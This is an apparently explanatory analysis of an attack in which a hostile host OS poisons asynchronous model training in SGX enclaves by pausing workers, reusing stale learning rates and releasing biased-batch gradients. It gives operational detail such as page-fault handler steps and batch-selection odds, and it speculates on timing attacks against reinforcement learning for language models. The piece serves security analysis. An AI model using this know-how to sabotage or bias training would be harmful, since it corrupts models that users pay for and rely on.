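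The simplest solution is to hold the attack thread until every other worker has finished, so that no other worker can repair the model. If the adversary then let the attack thread keep running, however, it would lower its own learning rate on schedule over its remaining epochs and train the model back towards its former accuracy, while the main program waited for it to finish. The adversary therefore ends the thread right after its last malicious update, in the way described above, and the main program outputs the parameters as they are at that point.

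It is less clear how precise the timing must be. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that a model that does not diverge recovers slowly, but give no recovery times. The group's code release, FPSG-UIUC's *hogwild_pytorch*, can simulate an attack while other workers run, which gives the model some time to recover.

Shumailov and colleagues provide some evidence that recovery can take very long. Their attacker changes only the order in which training examples reach the model and does not use an outdated learning rate. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and interfered only in the tenth epoch. When each batch in that epoch contained images of a single label, performance stayed lower for more than 90 epochs. A milder attack, which only sorted the batches from low loss to high, left the model three percentage points worse at epoch 100. An epoch contains hundreds of batches, whereas the attacks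 in *Game of Threads* use a handful of updates, so recovery times may differ. An adversary unsure of its timing might still compensate by using more updates.

### Why a biased minibatch favours its label

The indiscriminate attack does not let the adversary control how the model fails. An adversary who wants a spam filter to let spam through gains little if the filter also discards ordinary mail. In the focused attack, the adversary has some control over the errors by choosing the minibatch on which the attack thread computes its gradient.

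Minibatch bias is the share of a batch that carries the label the adversary wants to promote. Its effect follows from the loss function. A classifier computes a score, or logit, z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the correct label. Its gradient with respect to each logit is

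- p_j − 1 for the correct label (j = y)
- p_j for every other label

Training moves against the gradient, so each example pushes up the logit of its own label and pushes down all the others. (The update acts on the parameters, and the logits follow.) The algorithm averages over the batch. If m of the B examples carry label c, the average gradient for that label's logit is

g_c = (average of p_c over the batch) − m/B

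A batch therefore pushes label c up when c's share of the batch is larger than the average probability the model gives it.

In a batch of 64 images, suppose 19 have the target label and 5 have each of the other nine. If an untrained model gives every label a probability of 0.1, the gradient is 0.1 − 19/64 = −0.197 for the target's logit and 0.1 − 5/64 = +0.022 for each of the others, so the update raises the target's logit and lowers the rest. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) derives the same effect for the weights of a network's last layer, where each label gets a "reward" from its own examples and a "penalty" from those of other labels. With uniform predictions and identical features, the net update to a label's weights is proportional to the number of labels times that label's count, minus the total count. For this batch, that is 10·19 − 64 = 126 for the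 target and 10·5 − 64 = −14 for each of the others. The paper's theorem covers only the first step of training, and it applies to whole training sets with unequal classes.

The attack hits a trained model, for which the push is much smaller. A perfect model would give each image's correct label a probability of 1. The average of p_c would then equal m/B for any batch, the gradient would vanish, and bias would have no effect. Real models keep some error. Suppose that the model gives each correct label a probability of 1 − ε and spreads the remaining ε evenly over the other nine. With s = m/B for the share of the target label, the gradient becomes

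g_c = −ε·(10s − 1)/9

The push is zero for a balanced batch, where s = 0.1, and about −0.22ε for the batch with 19 target images. If ε is 0.01, the size of the push is only 0.0022. An honest worker would multiply it by the current learning rate, 0.001, and other batches with fewer images of that label would soon cancel it. At the old rate of 0.1, the same batch moves the model, to a first approximation, as far as a hundred such batches in a row would at the current rate.

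Real errors are spread less evenly. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue more generally that in a batch with only one label, every example pushes a given logit in the same direction, so averaging cannot reverse that direction. In a mixed batch, the direction depends on the size of each push, but a more biased batch is more likely to push towards the target.

Independent work by Shumailov and colleagues supports the view that unrepresentative batches of clean data can do serious harm. When they rearranged which images went into which batch, the best test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained with batches of 32, fell from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%. The models reached these accuracies in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only collecting data, and in nearly all later epochs they did little better than guessing. Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor, a hidden response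 to a particular pattern in an image, by choosing batches of clean images whose gradients imitated those of poisoned ones. In their most successful attack, which required full access to the model, images with the pattern received the attacker's label 91% of the time. But an attacker who assembles batches has far more freedom than one who pauses threads and must wait for a biased batch to occur by chance.

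The adversary has to pause the worker after it draws its batch and before it reads the parameters, so that on release the worker computes a fresh gradient from the biased batch. A stronger attack needs several attack threads, each holding one biased batch. Reusing the same thread, as in the indiscriminate attack, would not work because its next batch will almost certainly be an ordinary one. The adversary releases the threads one after another at the end of training, and each makes a single update.

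### How often a biased minibatch turns up

With ten equally common labels and random batches of 64, the number M of images with the target label follows a binomial distribution:

P(M = m) = (64 choose m)·0.1^m·0.9^(64−m)

A batch contains 6.4 target images on average. About one batch in 26,000 contains 18 or more, and about one in 99,000 contains 19 or more. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count 200 epochs before the first decay, which makes 156,250 batches at 50,000 images per epoch. About 6 of those batches should contain at least 18 target images, and about 1.6 should contain at least 19.

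In their own runs, however, the learning rate first falls at epoch 150, after which a paused worker no longer carries a rate of 0.1. This cuts the numbers by a quarter. The table applies the same calculation to the settings they consider practical.

| Batch size | Bias sought | Target images needed | Expected batches in 200 epochs | Expected batches in 150 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 40% | 13 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
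| 64 | 30% | 19 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 28% | 18 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 128 | 20% | 26 | 28 | 21 |

The estimate of one or two suitable batches fits a threshold of 19 images out of 64, or 29.7%. A strict 30% threshold would require 20 images, and the expected number of such batches over 150 epochs would drop to 0.3.

A worker draws an average of 1.2 batches with 19 target images in 150 epochs, but the chance that it draws at least one is about 69%. The chance that two given workers both do so is about 48%. More workers improve the odds, since each makes its own passes through the whole training set. With eight workers, the adversary can be almost certain that at least two will draw a suitable batch. The adversary can also lower its threshold to 18 target images, which raises each worker's chance to 99%.

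The adversary can choose a batch most easily if it knows the random seed that determines the batches. The PyTorch code uses a constant seed, so anyone can work out every batch's contents before training begins and pick the best one. If the seed is secret, the adversary has to count the target images through page faults while the worker draws them, and decide immediately whether to pause the worker or wait for a better batch. If no suitable batch appears before the first learning-rate decay, the adversary can still pause a worker on an ordinary batch and carry out the indiscriminate attack instead.

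Either way, the adversary must know which images carry the target label. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider this realistic because users may not treat labels as secret and often add a large public dataset to their own. An adversary that can tell which images share a label, but not what the label means, can still push the model towards that label.

The odds depend heavily on the number of labels. The paper motivates the focused attack with a spam filter, which has only two. If both are equally common, the most one-sided batch of 64 that a worker can expect in 150 epochs has about 49 examples of one label, or 77%. With a thousand equally common labels, a batch of 64 would essentially never contain 19 examples of the same label. The experiments cover only ten labels, so they do not show how much bias an adversary would need with two labels or a thousand.

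### Prediction rates for the chosen label

To measure the focused attack, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues used the prediction rate, the share of validation images that the model assigns to a given label. Since each label accounts for 10% of the images, an undisturbed model has a prediction rate of about 10% for each. They chose three target labels, numbered 1, 3 and 7, and averaged ten runs for each setting, all starting from the same trained model for a given batch size and label. For the settings likely to arise in practice, they report these rates for the target label:

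| Target label | Batches of 32, 40% bias, one attack thread | Batches of 64, 30% bias, two attack threads | Batches of 128, 20% bias, four attack threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 23.1% | 32.9% | 11.1% |
| Label 3 | 37.3% | 26.4% | 16.7% |
| Label 7 | 36.4% | 36.6% | 17.3% |

With batches of 32 or 64, one or two malicious updates raised the rate to between two and four times its normal level. The adversary cannot rely on an effect of a particular size, however. With the same batch size, bias and number of threads, label 1 reached 23% and label 3 reached 37%. These figures are averages, so individual runs may have varied more. Sanchez Vicarte's master's thesis, an earlier version of the work completed in December 2019, reported an increase to only about twice the normal rate.

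With batches of 128, the attack was weak. Four attack threads together raised the rate for label 1 by about one percentage point and the rates for the other two by about seven. With larger batches, however, the target's rate rose more consistently, while the rates for all the other labels fell. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attribute this to better gradients, because a larger sample represents the training data more faithfully. But this also makes strongly biased batches rare. A batch of 128 with about 30% bias would occur in roughly one training run out of 25,000. Small batches are strongly biased more often, but their updates are noisier. At a batch size of 32, adding attack threads tended to make the model diverge.

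A user who expects accuracy above 90% would notice the successful attacks when testing the model. If a model assigns 37% of the images to a label that only 10% carry, at least 27% of its answers are wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 73%. The weak results at batch size 128 might be harder to spot, because a prediction rate of 17% requires only 7% of the answers to be wrong, and an undisturbed model could make that many errors.

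All these figures date from 2020 and come from a small image classifier with ten evenly represented labels. They show that an old learning rate and a biased batch can steer such a model, but they give little indication of how strongly the same method would affect a large language model, which has tens of thousands of possible outputs that occur with very uneven frequencies.

### Bias above 50%

By the reasoning above, more bias should always push the model more strongly towards the target. To test this, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ran the attack on label 3 with batches of 128 and raised the bias in steps from 20% to 100%. The prediction rate rose as expected up to a bias of 50%, but beyond that the results became unpredictable. Other target labels showed a similar pattern. This hardly limits the adversary, since batches of 128 with so much bias never occur by chance, but it means that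 the explanation of the attack is incomplete.

They offer two hypotheses. The first is that the large learning rate makes the outcome erratic, but they doubt this because they saw the same behaviour in a variant of the attack that uses the small, fully decayed rate. The second, which they did not test, is that the model is not robust to such one-sided batches because normal training never includes them.

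The formula for the gradient makes the result more puzzling. In a batch with only the target label, m/B is 1, so the gradient for the target's logit is negative whatever the model predicts, and a small enough update should always raise that logit. The large step may be one reason why the formula fails, but it cannot explain the variant with the small rate. Batch normalisation, which the paper does not discuss, may be another reason. ResNet-18 rescales its internal values using averages over the current batch, and during training it also updates the running averages that it later uses for single images. A batch with only one kind of image would distort both sets of averages in ways that the gradient at the logits does not capture.

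## Attacks that combine many outdated gradients

The two attacks above work only if the learning rate falls during training and each worker keeps its own copy of it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a third variant that needs neither condition. Each malicious update is as small as an honest one, so the adversary uses many of them. It holds back many workers, lets them compute gradients from the same state of the model, and then releases all their updates.

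### Reading together and writing together

The adversary chooses a target label and proceeds in three steps:

1. It waits until the learning rate has fully decayed. If the rate never changes, it waits until shortly before training ends.
2. It watches N workers and pauses each one once the worker has drawn a batch biased towards the target label, before the worker reads the parameters.
3. When all N workers hold such a batch, it lets every one of them read the parameters, and only then lets them apply their updates.

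The adversary can use page faults for the first pause. A worker touches the model's memory pages only after drawing a complete batch, so a fault on those pages stops it at the right moment. If there are more workers than processor cores, the fastest workers would write their updates before the slowest had read anything, so the adversary has to pause each worker a second time, between computing its gradient and applying it. The SGX prototype carried out only the focused attack, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that the same techniques cover the other variants. Their released code can run the first two attacks through the operating system but only simulates the third.

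The combined effect of the N updates is

θ_new = θ − α·(g₁(θ) + g₂(θ) + … + g_N(θ))

Applying N gradients computed from the same parameters, each at learning rate α, is equivalent to taking a single step at rate N·α on all N batches pooled together. With α = 0.001 and 100 workers, the combined rate is 0.1, the rate at which training began. Synchronous training also starts with N such gradients, but it averages them before taking the step, whereas asynchronous training applies each one in full.

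### Why ordinary gradients cancel and biased ones add up

Releasing many ordinary updates at once has little effect on a trained model. At convergence, the gradient over the whole training set is close to zero, so the gradient of a single batch is mostly sampling noise, which differs from batch to batch. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues conjecture that such updates push the model in unpredictable directions around a minimum of the loss. In their experiments, even large numbers of stale updates did not noticeably change a converged model's accuracy.

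Four steps of length 1 that point north, south, east and west add up to nothing, while four that all point north add up to a step of length 4. For N steps of length 1, let ρ be the average cosine of the angle between two of them. Then

(length of the sum)² = N + N·(N − 1)·ρ

If the directions are random, ρ is about 0 and the sum has a typical length of √N, which is 10 for 100 workers. If they all agree, ρ is 1 and the length is N, or 100 for the same number of workers. Even slight agreement matters when there are many workers. With ρ = 0.05, the sum has a length of about 24 for 100 workers and about 226 for 1,000, compared with about 10 and 32 for random directions.

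Biased batches produce this agreement because each one tends to raise the logit of the target label, whichever images it contains. These effects add up, while much of the noise cancels. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues conjecture that gradients computed from the same state become more similar as the bias rises. They infer this from the damage the updates do, and do not report measuring the angles between the gradients.

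Bias alone does not explain why the workers should all read the same state. Take the one-parameter model with curvature λ again, and suppose that the biased batches have their minimum at b, while the full training set has its minimum at 0. If N workers start from x = 0 and take turns, each reading the latest value, they move x to

b·(1 − (1 − αλ)^N)

which stays short of b as long as αλ is below 1. If they all read x = 0 first, they move it to N·αλ·b. With α = 0.001, λ = 200 and 100 workers, taking turns brings x almost exactly to b, but reading together sends it to 20b. In a flat direction with λ = 1, the two results are nearly the same, 0.095b and 0.1b. Reading together therefore does most of its extra damage where the valley is steep, because no worker sees that the others have already gone far enough.

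### How long the adversary has to wait

With hundreds of workers, the adversary may be able to use less biased batches than in the focused attack. By the binomial calculation above, about 0.33% of 32-image batches contain at least 9 images of a given label. A worker draws such a batch roughly once every 300 batches, or about five times per epoch.

The adversary must wait until every worker has found a suitable batch. If the workers draw their batches independently, the last of 100 workers finds one after about one epoch on average, and the last of 1,000 after about one and a half. Workers that find one sooner stay paused until the last worker does. These pauses are far shorter than in the learning-rate attacks, where a worker may have to stay paused for 200 epochs.

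The table gives the waiting time for other levels of bias, together with the numbers of attack threads that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues simulated.

| Bias sought | Target images needed out of 32 | Share of batches | Average wait for one worker | Attack threads simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 3.6% | 28 batches | 100 to 1,000 |
| 28% | 9 | 0.33% | 300 batches (0.2 epochs) | none |
| 30% | 10 | 0.08% | 1,240 batches (0.8 epochs) | 100 to 1,000 |
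| 40% | 13 | 0.00055% | 182,000 batches (116 epochs) | 25 to 600 |
| 100% | 32 | practically 0 | never | 20 to 50 |

At 40%, only 58% of the workers would draw a suitable batch in the 100 epochs that remain after the last drop in the learning rate. If the learning rate is constant, or if a separate server stores it, the adversary can pause a worker on a suitable batch at any point in the run. About 95% of the workers would draw one over all 350 epochs.

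Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect one worker to draw about 1,000 batches with a bias of at least 28% in 200 epochs, and conclude that the effects they measured at 30% could occur in practice. The attack needs far fewer such batches, since each worker has to find only one. The number of workers limits the attack much more than the number of suitable batches does.

### Simulated attacks with up to 1,000 threads

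The experiments again started from a saved, fully trained model, this time with 93% accuracy. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues targeted label 0, which the undisturbed model predicted 9.7% of the time. They used batches of 32, applied every update at the fully decayed learning rate, and averaged ten runs for each setting.

Accuracy fell at all four levels of bias, and stronger bias took fewer threads to lower it. The ranges in the table reflect this, with simulations at 20% and 30% bias going up to 1,000 threads and those with single-label batches stopping at 50. These results support the idea that biased gradients add up, since every update used the same small learning rate.

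The model also shifted towards label 0, generally in proportion to the number of threads. More bias in the batches led to more bias in the model, except when the batches contained only label 0. An adversary can therefore use the same attack to promote a label or only to ruin the model, but needs biased batches in both cases.

The exception resembles the erratic results of the focused attack above 50% bias. Because of it, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues doubt that the large learning rate caused those results. But fifty updates computed from the same state amount to one step at a rate of 0.05, fifty times the current rate, so overly large steps could still explain both cases.

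### Whether enough workers exist

In his master's thesis, Sanchez Vicarte described his most powerful attack on accuracy as one that requires only unsynchronised updates, which fits this variant. In practice, it also requires many workers. Eight workers at a rate of 0.001 produce a combined rate of 0.008, which is less than the 0.01 that the model withstood in the middle of training. Chiron's accuracy measurements used eight enclaves, and the example command in FPSG-UIUC's code for an attack through the operating system starts three worker processes. *Asynchronous Iterations in Optimization* (2021) cites an asynchronous run with 40 workers.

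An adversary with too few workers cannot easily compensate by reusing them. The simulation code can repeat the attack in stages, for instance 100 stages of 60 threads each, but its threads apply an update only when their batch is biased. Real workers would also apply the hundreds of ordinary updates they compute between biased batches, which would repair much of the damage.

This variant is most useful against training systems with thousands of processors, which do exist. Some of these systems store the learning rate on a parameter server, which defeats the attacks that rely on an old rate. The attack would need fewer workers if the final learning rate were higher. At a constant rate of 0.01, for example, ten workers would reach a combined rate of 0.1.

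A model that hundreds of workers had really trained might nevertheless resist the attack better than the one in the simulation. In ordinary training with N equally fast workers, each update lags N − 1 steps behind. In the attack, the first update has no lag and the last has a lag of N − 1, so by this measure the updates are fresher than usual. Training with N workers must therefore already tolerate such lags. In the one-parameter model, updates with a constant lag τ follow

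x(t+1) = x(t) − αλ·x(t−τ)

and x converges only if αλ is below 2·sin(π/(4τ + 2)). Without a lag the limit is 2, as before. With a lag of 99 it is about 0.016. If 100 workers have trained the model to a point where αλ lies below this limit, 100 simultaneous updates multiply its distance from the minimum by a factor between 1 and −0.58. They do not throw it further out, although biased batches can still shift it towards their own minimum. The simulation needs only a saved model, however many workers trained it, so it does not test this kind of resistance.

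Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, an attack that doesn't need biased batches. Gradients computed before a model has converged should all point roughly downhill, and therefore in similar directions, even if their batches are ordinary. The adversary would need to know when the model is still some way from convergence. One such time is right after the last drop in the learning rate, when accuracy is known to fluctuate while the model adjusts. The adversary could let many workers compute their gradients at that point and apply them all at the end.

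This would spare the adversary from watching the training data, but the model is already close to a minimum at that stage, so the downhill part that the gradients share may be small. The workers would also have to hold their gradients for up to 100 epochs, and such old updates are easier to reject than those of the main variant.

### Convergence under an adversarial scheduler

Alistarh and colleagues studied hostile scheduling two years before *Game of Threads*. In their model, n threads share an array of d parameters, which they read one entry at a time and change by atomic addition. The scheduler can use the algorithm and the outcomes of all random draws so far to choose which thread takes the next step, so it could identify a biased batch just as the poisoning adversary does.

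Their guarantee applies to strongly convex losses, which have a single valley that curves upwards everywhere. It bounds the probability that training fails, meaning that the model never comes within a distance √ε of the minimum during T updates. With the learning rate that their theorem prescribes, this probability is at most

(M² + 4LM·√(ε·d·τ_max·n)) / (c²·ε·T)

times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the starting distance. Here c measures how strongly the loss curves at its flattest, L how quickly the gradients can change, and M how large they can be. The maximum delay τ_max is the largest number of updates that can overlap with a single one.

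Earlier bounds grew in proportion to τ_max, whereas this one grows with √(τ_max·n). With n = 8 threads and a maximum delay of τ_max = 20,000 updates, the square root is only 400. The improvement is possible because a thread that spends a long time on one update cannot complete many others meanwhile, so long delays must be rare. However, the guarantee requires a learning rate that shrinks as the possible delay grows.

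The lower bound comes from the two-thread example above. With a fixed learning rate α, the adversary can slow training in proportion to the delay τ once τ is long enough that (1 − α)^τ is at most α/2. The required delay is 29 steps at α = 0.1 and about 7,600 at α = 0.001. This does not contradict the upper bound, which only covers learning rates too small for such a delay to slow training in this way.

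Some later guarantees do not depend on the maximum delay. The bounds in *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) depend on the number of workers instead. The paper gives the example of two workers, one of which needs a microsecond per gradient and the other a second. The slow worker's gradients are a million updates old, but 99.9999% of updates have no delay, so training should go well.

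The proof compares the real parameters with those of an imaginary run that has roughly no delays. The difference between the two is the sum of the gradients that the other workers have yet to deliver, each multiplied by the learning rate. With N workers and gradients no larger than G, it is at most

(N − 1)·α·G

however long any worker sleeps. The proof assumes the worst case, in which all the pending gradients point the same way. In ordinary training their noise mostly cancels, and the third variant tries to bring about the worst case on purpose.

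Most of these later guarantees assume something about the delays that the poisoning adversary violates. For smooth losses, Mishchenko and colleagues assume that delays are independent of the data, and they note that this can fail even without an adversary, for instance when longer inputs take longer to process. *Faster Stochastic Optimization with Arbitrary Delays via Asynchronous Mini-Batching* (Attia, Gaash and Koren, 2024) allows an adversary to choose the delays, but only if it fixes them all before training starts. An adversary that pauses workers according to the labels in their batches satisfies neither condition.

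The problem comes from how the proofs number the updates. *ASAGA* (2016) explains that the usual method counts them in the order they reach the shared model, which tacitly assumes that computing time does not depend on the sample. If workers with many images of one label always write last, the early updates underrepresent that label and the late ones overrepresent it. Alistarh and colleagues also order updates by their first write, and they let the scheduler see the random draws. It is unclear whether their bound avoids this problem.

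*Improved asynchronous parallel optimization analysis for stochastic incremental methods* (2018) avoids part of the problem by having each worker read the parameters before it draws a sample. The PyTorch code draws the batch first, so the adversary can inspect it and then decide which state of the model the worker will read. *Bringing Order to Asynchronous SGD* (2026) studies delays that depend on the data, and its experiments tie them to characteristics of individual images. These delays represent computers that handle some inputs more slowly, a milder problem than a scheduler that selects batches by label.

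### Slow training and a damaged final model

Attia and colleagues also prove that ordinary asynchronous training with a fixed learning rate must get worse as the maximum delay grows. Their proof uses almost the same schedule as the third variant. The loss is ½βw², and N machines all compute their gradient at the starting point w(1). They then apply their updates one after another, which moves the parameter to

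(1 − N·α·β)·w(1)

With αβ = 0.2 and 100 machines, the result is −19·w(1). In the steep valley of the previous section, a single late update at the old learning rate would have moved w just as far out.

In the proof, this burst comes at the beginning, and later undelayed updates undo it in 14 steps, as they did in that valley, so the adversary only wastes some time. In the poisoning attack, the burst comes at the end, so the user receives −19·w(1).

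A convergence guarantee can hold in both cases, because many of these guarantees don't cover the last state of the model. Alistarh and colleagues bound the chance that the model never comes close to the minimum, so a model that comes close and is then ruined counts as a success. For convex losses, Mishchenko and colleagues bound the error of an average over all the model's states. After a million updates, the last state has a weight of about one millionth in a plain average. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, their guarantee applies to a state picked at random from the whole run. The training code that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked, however, returns the last state.

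Recovery is also less certain for a neural network than for a model with a convex loss, which further honest training brings back to the same minimum. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and a large enough change to its weights can leave the model in a worse one.

Alistarh and colleagues saw that a delayed thread could drive the model out of the region it had reached, so they designed a second algorithm to prevent this. It divides training into epochs, halves the learning rate after each one, and accepts an update only in the epoch in which a thread computed it. In the last epoch, each thread also collects its own gradients separately, and the algorithm adds them all up at the end. Alistarh and colleagues prove, again for strongly convex losses, that the final result is close to the minimum on average. The epoch rule would reject an update that a worker had held since an earlier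 epoch. In the third variant, however, the workers compute and apply their gradients within the same epoch, so the rule would accept them. The proof that the algorithm withstands such updates does not extend to neural networks.

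## How far the experiments go and where the attack's conditions hold today

The 2020 experiments by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues used two separate programs because no framework for asynchronous training in SGX was publicly available. One program ran in a real SGX enclave but did not train a model, and the other trained an image classifier outside any enclave.

### The prototype inside an enclave

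The enclave program is written in C and ran on a Core i7-6700K, a desktop processor with SGX. It follows the same order of operations as the PyTorch code. A main thread creates a model with random weights in enclave memory, loads CIFAR-10 and starts several workers. Each worker repeatedly picks random images, copies them into a private buffer and accesses the model. The workers compute no gradients and only accumulate data in shared memory, so the program cannot be used to measure how an attack affects accuracy.

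The attack runs in the kernel, in a modified page-fault handler:

1. The handler stops every worker except one at its first access to the model.
2. It makes all images with the target label unavailable. The remaining worker causes a fault whenever it reads one, and the handler counts these faults.
3. A fault on the model's own pages marks the end of a batch. If the count is still below the threshold, the handler resets it and lets the worker continue.
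4. When the count reaches the threshold, the handler holds this worker at its latest fault and releases the others, which run to the end.
5. The handler releases the held worker, which applies its outdated learning rate, and the operating system then terminates it.

The worker may still be drawing its batch in step 4, but the remaining images cannot lower the count. A run counts as a success if the SGX program finishes without crashing and the kernel log ends with "Attack complete". The demonstration takes about five minutes.

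Stopping the other workers during the search probably makes the count more reliable. All threads of a process share its page tables, so another worker could otherwise make a page available just before the attack thread reads it, and the handler would miss the access. But in a full training run, the search could last up to 150 epochs, and with the other workers stopped, the user would wait up to about 40% longer for her model. An adversary could avoid this delay by letting all workers train during the search, but the experiments with the prototype do not cover that harder case.

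A CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072 bytes, so if the images lie back to back in memory, four of them fill three pages and each page holds data from two images. A handler that counts every fault on a page containing a target image would also count accesses to some neighbouring images, unless the program pads each image to a full page. The adversary could still tell the four images apart by the combination of pages each one occupies.

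In the paper, the images are stored outside the enclave, each with a signed hash, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues write in the description of the released code that the program loads them into enclave memory. They say this difference does not affect the attack, which is plausible because the operating system controls the page tables in both cases.

### The PyTorch experiments and the released code

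All accuracy figures and prediction rates in *Game of Threads* come from the PyTorch program, with the malicious updates applied to a saved model. For the focused attack, the researchers added code that let a thread update the model only if its batch had the required bias. This allowed them to automate many runs, and they describe it as functionally equivalent to pausing threads and watching page faults.

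For the attacks that reuse an old learning rate, starting from a saved model is a convincing substitute for attacking a live run, because the malicious updates arrive after all other workers have finished. The arithmetic of an update is also the same inside an enclave. But this method does not show that an adversary can find a biased batch before the learning rate falls and then hold the worker for the rest of the run.

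The researchers also had to add learning-rate decay to the PyTorch example, which they list as their only change to its code. The addition was reasonable because decay is normal practice, but without it, neither of the attacks that depend on an old learning rate would have worked on the example.

The released code goes further than the published figures by including a script that pauses workers through the operating system during a live PyTorch run. The script covers these same two attacks but not the one that combines many gradients. A live run takes more than eight hours, compared with half an hour for the simulated attacks. The paper has Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) badges for available and functional code, which are separate from the ACM's badge for results that other researchers have reproduced.

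### The gap between the two halves

No published experiment has shown a hostile operating system ruining a real model trained in an enclave. The conclusion that one could is a strong inference from experiments that tested the two halves of the attack separately.

The PyTorch program would need some redesign to run in SGX. Its workers are separate processes that share the model through ordinary memory, but two SGX enclaves cannot share protected memory. A developer would have to turn the workers into threads of one enclave, as in the C prototype, or connect several enclaves through a parameter server, as in Chiron. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expected tools such as Haven and Graphene, which run ordinary programs in enclaves, to help.

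Such a redesign could change how workers read data and how they end, and the attack depends on both. For example, many training programs load batches in advance on separate threads. Page faults would then reveal a biased batch before any worker used it, and the adversary would have to determine which worker would receive it.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of models. The master's thesis that preceded the paper by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues adds a closer analysis of a LeNet-style network, but it is smaller than ResNet-18. Nobody seems to have measured the attack on text or on data with rare labels.

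### Whether the user would notice

The attacked program tests the model's accuracy after its workers finish, so the user would normally see the result before she uses the model. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) describes an outsourcing arrangement in which the user sets a minimum accuracy and checks it when she receives the model. That paper's attack can pass such a check because it aims to increase the model's energy use and response time. An asynchronous poisoning attack makes the model's predictions worse, so to pass the check it would have to keep accuracy from falling below the minimum.

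Only the weaker published results might pass a test of overall accuracy. The user could still catch some of those by comparing how often the model predicts each label with how often that label occurs. With 500 held-out images and a true share of 10%, the measured rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. With batches of 128, the model predicted label 7 in 17% of cases, which would be more than five standard deviations too high.

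The adversary would also struggle to keep the damage just below the point of detection. The model is encrypted, so the adversary cannot measure accuracy after each malicious update, and it may not know the lowest accuracy the user will accept. It could test the attack on a public dataset first, but the effect of the published attacks varied considerably from label to label.

If the model fails the check, the user still has a bill to pay and no usable model. She has no proof of sabotage, because bad settings or an unlucky run could produce the same results. If she is training on a new kind of data, she may not know what accuracy to expect.

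### Work since 2020

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the attack or an extension to larger models. The closest later experiments are the data-ordering attacks of Shumailov and colleagues.

Some newer designs still assume that interrupting a program cannot affect its result. One example comes from Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, a system presented in February 2026 that records everything a host passes into a protected program. Each new input e updates a running hash:

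h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

The user computes the same chain from the data she sent. If the results match, she knows the program received exactly her inputs in the right order. Huang and colleagues trained two small image classifiers this way in an AMD SEV virtual machine. They also trained a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 in Penglai, a TEE for RISC-V processors, which they ran in an emulator.

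They model the program as a state machine, in which a function gives the next state from the current state and the input, if there is one. Interrupts that the operating system handles by itself leave the state unchanged. They use this model to prove that if the starting state is correct and the hash matches, the final state is trustworthy.

The model assumes that a program's current state and input determine its next state. This holds for a program with a single thread, but when several workers race to update shared parameters, the next state also depends on which worker runs next. Two runs could then receive identical inputs and produce identical hashes but end with different trained models. The case studies in *EXIA* do not describe asynchronous training, so the assumption may well hold for them. Huang and colleagues cite the attack by Shumailov and colleagues as a reason to record the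 order of inputs, but their hash does not cover the order in which threads run.

### The conditions in present-day systems

An asynchronous poisoning attack requires workers that update a shared model without waiting for each other. The adversary must control the scheduler and be able to end training soon after a malicious update. The table applies these conditions to several kinds of system. Only the first row is based on experiments, and the others are inferences that no study seems to have tested.

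| System | Workers update without waiting | Host can delay a single worker | Host can end training after a malicious update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX enclave with several worker threads | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the program tolerates a lost worker |
| Synchronous training on GPUs | No | No, the others wait for it | No outdated update to exploit |
| Asynchronous reinforcement learning for language models | Usually only when generating answers | Yes | No outdated gradient to exploit |
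| Asynchronous federated learning with the server in a TEE | Yes | Yes, by delaying its messages | Depends on how the server decides to stop |
| One confidential virtual machine with all workers | Yes, if training is asynchronous | Probably, with difficulty | Usually not |
| One confidential virtual machine per worker | Yes, if training is asynchronous | Yes | Yes, if the system tolerates a lost worker |

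### Synchronous training on GPUs

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues noted that enclaves limited their attack to training on CPUs. The large asynchronous systems they cite, Downpour and Project Adam, date from 2012 and 2014, when big CPU clusters could still outperform GPUs at training deep networks. GPUs have since become standard. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, cite research in which GPUs trained common models 10 to 30 times faster than CPUs.

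Most large models now train synchronously. Each of N GPUs computes a gradient on its own part of the batch. The GPUs average these gradients and all apply the same update:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α·(g₁(θ(t)) + … + g_N(θ(t)))/N

In synchronous training, every worker computes its gradient from the current parameters, and the next step cannot begin until all the gradients have arrived. If the host pauses one worker, the whole run stops, and when the worker resumes it has the same learning rate as the others. The order in which gradients arrive may change the rounding of their sum, but there is no evidence that this would let an adversary steer a model.

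The attack therefore poses little threat to most large-scale training in 2026. However, developers did not choose synchronous training to resist hostile schedulers, and they could lose its protection if they switched to an asynchronous method for speed.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

Asynchronous methods have become common in reinforcement learning for language models. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating long answers is slow, so some machines generate continuously while others train on answers that have already arrived. Those answers often come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained.

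The generating machines do not change the model. The training machines compute the gradients themselves, usually synchronously, using the current parameters and learning rate. An adversary that delays a generating machine can make that machine's answers stale, but cannot release an old gradient or bring back an old learning rate.

A host might still influence which answers the model learns from. Long answers take longer to generate, so timing can reveal their length even if the text is encrypted. A host could shift training towards short answers by repeatedly delaying machines that are producing long ones. Age limits could make this easier if the system discards answers that arrive too late. Such an attack would resemble the data-ordering attacks of Shumailov and colleagues more than the attack in *Game of Threads*.

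### Federated learning

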